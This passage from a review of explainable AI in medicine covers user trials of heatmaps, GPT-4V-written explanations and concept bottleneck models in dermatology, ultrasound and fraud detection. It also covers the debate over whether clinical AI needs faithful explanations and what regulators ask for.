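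Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested explanations that name clinical findings. In one experiment, 623 members of the public had to tell melanomas from moles. In another, 153 primary care physicians had to name a wider range of skin diseases. Each participant saw 12 cases. The AI was right on ten of them in the public experiment and on an average of 9.5 in the physicians' experiment.

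Participants were randomly assigned to see the prediction alone or with a heatmap, similar images or a written explanation from the vision-language model GPT-4V. The written explanations mention findings such as an irregular border, so they are concept explanations. But GPT-4V wrote them to justify the prediction of a separate network, and nothing ties the findings it named to how that network reached its answer. The public's accuracy changed by this many percentage points:

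| Shown with the prediction | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| GPT-4V's text | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The text made people follow the AI more, whether or not the AI was right. Xu and colleagues estimate that the text added 4.8 points of harm compared with the prediction alone (95% interval 0.3 to 9.3).

The text still gave the best overall accuracy, because the AI was usually right. Compared with showing the prediction alone, adding the text raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. If these effects stayed the same for other models, the text would raise average accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. A trial that reports only average accuracy can therefore favour an explanation that makes errors harder to catch.

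The physicians started from a much lower level, naming the correct disease first in 11.5% of cases. The AI raised this by 21.5 points. The prediction alone helped most (25.8 points, 95% interval 16.8 to 34.9) and GPT-4V's text helped least (17.7 points), though the difference could be due to chance. Wrong predictions hardly affected accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the physicians' expertise.

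The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it appears. Wrong advice can lower accuracy only by changing correct answers, and the physicians had few correct answers to begin with. Xu and colleagues also classify people as "deferential" if they got every case wrong on which the AI was wrong. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a three in four chance of meeting this definition. The comparison with 320 medical students is more useful, because they did the same task as the physicians and relied on the AI more.

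The text did have one benefit for physicians. Their confidence correlated more strongly with their accuracy (0.49) than it did without AI (0.08).

### Differences between clinicians

An average can also hide differences between clinicians. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images. The clinicians assessed 65 images without help, 65 with a model's estimate, and 65 with the estimate and an explanation. The explanations consisted of heatmaps and similar images from the training data, with no named concepts.

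The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when clinicians saw the model's estimates, and to 14.3 when they also saw explanations. Based on the reported standard deviations, a 95% interval for the change after adding explanations runs from an improvement of 6.6 days to a worsening of 3.8. Nicolson and colleagues compared the stages as if different people had taken part in each. Comparing each clinician's own results across stages might have been more precise. The explanations always came last, so practice could account for some of the improvement.

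Clinicians reacted very differently to the explanations. One agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. Those who found the explanations helpful tended to improve. But nothing the researchers knew beforehand, including age, experience and attitude to AI, predicted who would benefit.

Nicolson and colleagues also measured appropriate reliance, which means relying on the model when it is more accurate than the user and not when it is less accurate. It rose from 65.8% to 69.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Confidence also rose slightly. The fall in trust in the published study was not statistically significant, though Nicolson states in the thesis that explanations can reduce trust when they don't match how users reason.

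*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a similar result for 35 neurosurgeons reading brain MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and heatmaps. The increase from adding heatmaps was not significant.

### Trials of named concepts

Few trials have tested concept explanations that determine the model's output. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) gave a bottleneck model to 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology. The model scored 22 findings, such as plaques and scale, and used the scores to judge whether a lesion was malignant. It was right on seven of the ten images in the study.

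The doctors could change any score with a slider and see the new prediction. Seven made a total of 93 changes, 14 of which changed the model's answer. All 12 saw the concepts, so there was no comparison group to test whether concepts helped. Furby and colleagues included groups without explanations in a second study, in which 104 people played blackjack with a model's advice. They conclude that concepts brought people's decisions closer to the model's but did not significantly improve accuracy. Agreement alone is a poor goal when the model is wrong on three images out of ten.

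Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging result in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*. They asked 363 members of the public to decide whether emails were fraudulent. The model used six concepts, such as "time pressure". Accuracy was 76% without AI, 81% when people saw the model's answer and 83% when they also saw its concepts. When the model was wrong, people who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer (p = 0.047).

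A radiologist can check a film for the concept a model reports, just as a reader can check an email for time pressure. Suppose the invented drain model displays its score for $D$ as "pleural line". On the 40 films with a line but no drain, it would report no line, and a radiologist who looked would see the error. The false label would still help the radiologist catch the patients the model missed. Nothing would look wrong on the 160 films with both a line and a drain, so nobody would discover the shortcut from them.

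Bogani and colleagues ran a second experiment, on telling two species of sparrow apart, and conclude that concepts help only when the task seems difficult, the concepts are easy to identify and people actively use the model. In medicine, the concepts may often be hard to identify, since even specialists disagree about whether a slide shows cribriform glands.

No trial in this report has compared true concept explanations with equally sensible false ones while keeping the predictions the same. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a partial attempt. For ten cases, the researchers shuffled the patient features shown as contributing to the recommended dose, without telling the doctors. But experts had first made sure that none of the false explanations would fit even a rare clinical situation. The test was therefore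 about plausibility, because doctors could reject the false explanations using medical knowledge alone.

### Whether clinical use needs faithful explanations

Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI must be explainable and found no consensus. The most prominent opponent of such a requirement, the philosopher Alex John London, argues that medicine already relies on treatments that trials show to work, even though nobody fully understands their mechanisms. He also argues that less accurate tests harm patients, so doctors should not accept one just because they can understand how it reaches its results.

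Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues call rigorous validation "a more direct means of achieving the goals often associated with explainability". *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* compares AI with laboratory tests, where doctors know the chemistry in general but can't explain an individual result.

One trial gives some support to the view that explanations help. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, 121 participants saw an AI's advice with its performance figures, the contribution of each feature, or examples. All three groups detected 60–62% of infections, compared with 10% using a standard clinical rule. The performance figures worked as well as the explanations.

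The best reply is that a drug's effect usually carries over to a new hospital, while a model's accuracy may not. Blackman and Veerapen cite a diabetic retinopathy model that could not grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting. They answer that such failures call for better data and open reporting of how the model was developed, and that a sensible explanation can accompany a wrong answer. Both points are right, but validation can miss a shortcut, as it did for the drain model at the hospital where many patients had drains. With a faithful explanation, the developers would know which patients to test the model on.

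Developers need to know what information a model relies on more than doctors at the bedside do. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that turned out to use visits from a priest. Someone inspecting the model before a hospital adopts it can act on this, but a doctor treating one patient has little use for it.

Validating a tool also doesn't ensure that people will act on its output. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) discusses a system in Copenhagen that monitors emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher to a possible cardiac arrest. The system detected more cases than the dispatchers did, and detected them faster. But in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received its alerts did not recognise significantly more cases than those who didn't, because they rarely acted on the alerts adequately.

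The missing explanations may be one reason, and false alarms are another. Fewer than 1% of calls involve a cardiac arrest, so if a system wrongly flags 3% of the others, about three quarters of its alerts will be false. The trial did not test whether explanations would have helped.

According to Blackman and Veerapen, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin denies that deep networks necessarily predict better than interpretable models. She attributes some of the networks' apparent advantage to overfitting on benchmark data, and expects models with a constrained design and built-in domain knowledge to be more stable. London's argument is no reason to prefer an opaque model to an equally accurate interpretable one.

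Even a transparent formula can have misnamed inputs, as happens when label information leaks into a bottleneck model's concept scores. Amann and colleagues cite evidence that people can be worse at spotting errors in a transparent model, possibly because they have too much information to process.

A third position is that different claims about an explanation should require different evidence. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, distinguish predictive accuracy, physiological plausibility, faithfulness, users' understanding and benefit to patients, and say that evidence for one does not establish another. They want trials to compare users with and without explanations, keep the AI's predictions the same, and measure whether users detect errors, accept good advice and reject bad advice. Jabbour and colleagues'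 trial comes close to this design.

One objection is that this doesn't tell a hospital whether to buy an accurate model without explanations. Stan and colleagues could answer that the hospital should judge the model on its demonstrated accuracy and benefit to patients, without assuming that adding an explanation would make it safer.

### What regulators ask for

According to the University of Michigan, the US FDA calls on developers in its guidance to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review the reasoning. Jabbour and colleagues' results cast doubt on whether such a review will catch errors, at least when the explanation is a heatmap.

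The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI lists transparency among the requirements for trustworthy AI in its ethics guidelines, which are not law. Amann and colleagues report that the group considers explainability useful but not necessary. It says developers of systems without explanations should provide transparency in other ways, such as by documenting the data and algorithms and communicating openly about what the system can and can't do. Blackman and Veerapen found disagreement over whether patients have a legal right to an explanation or whether the legal texts only recommend one.
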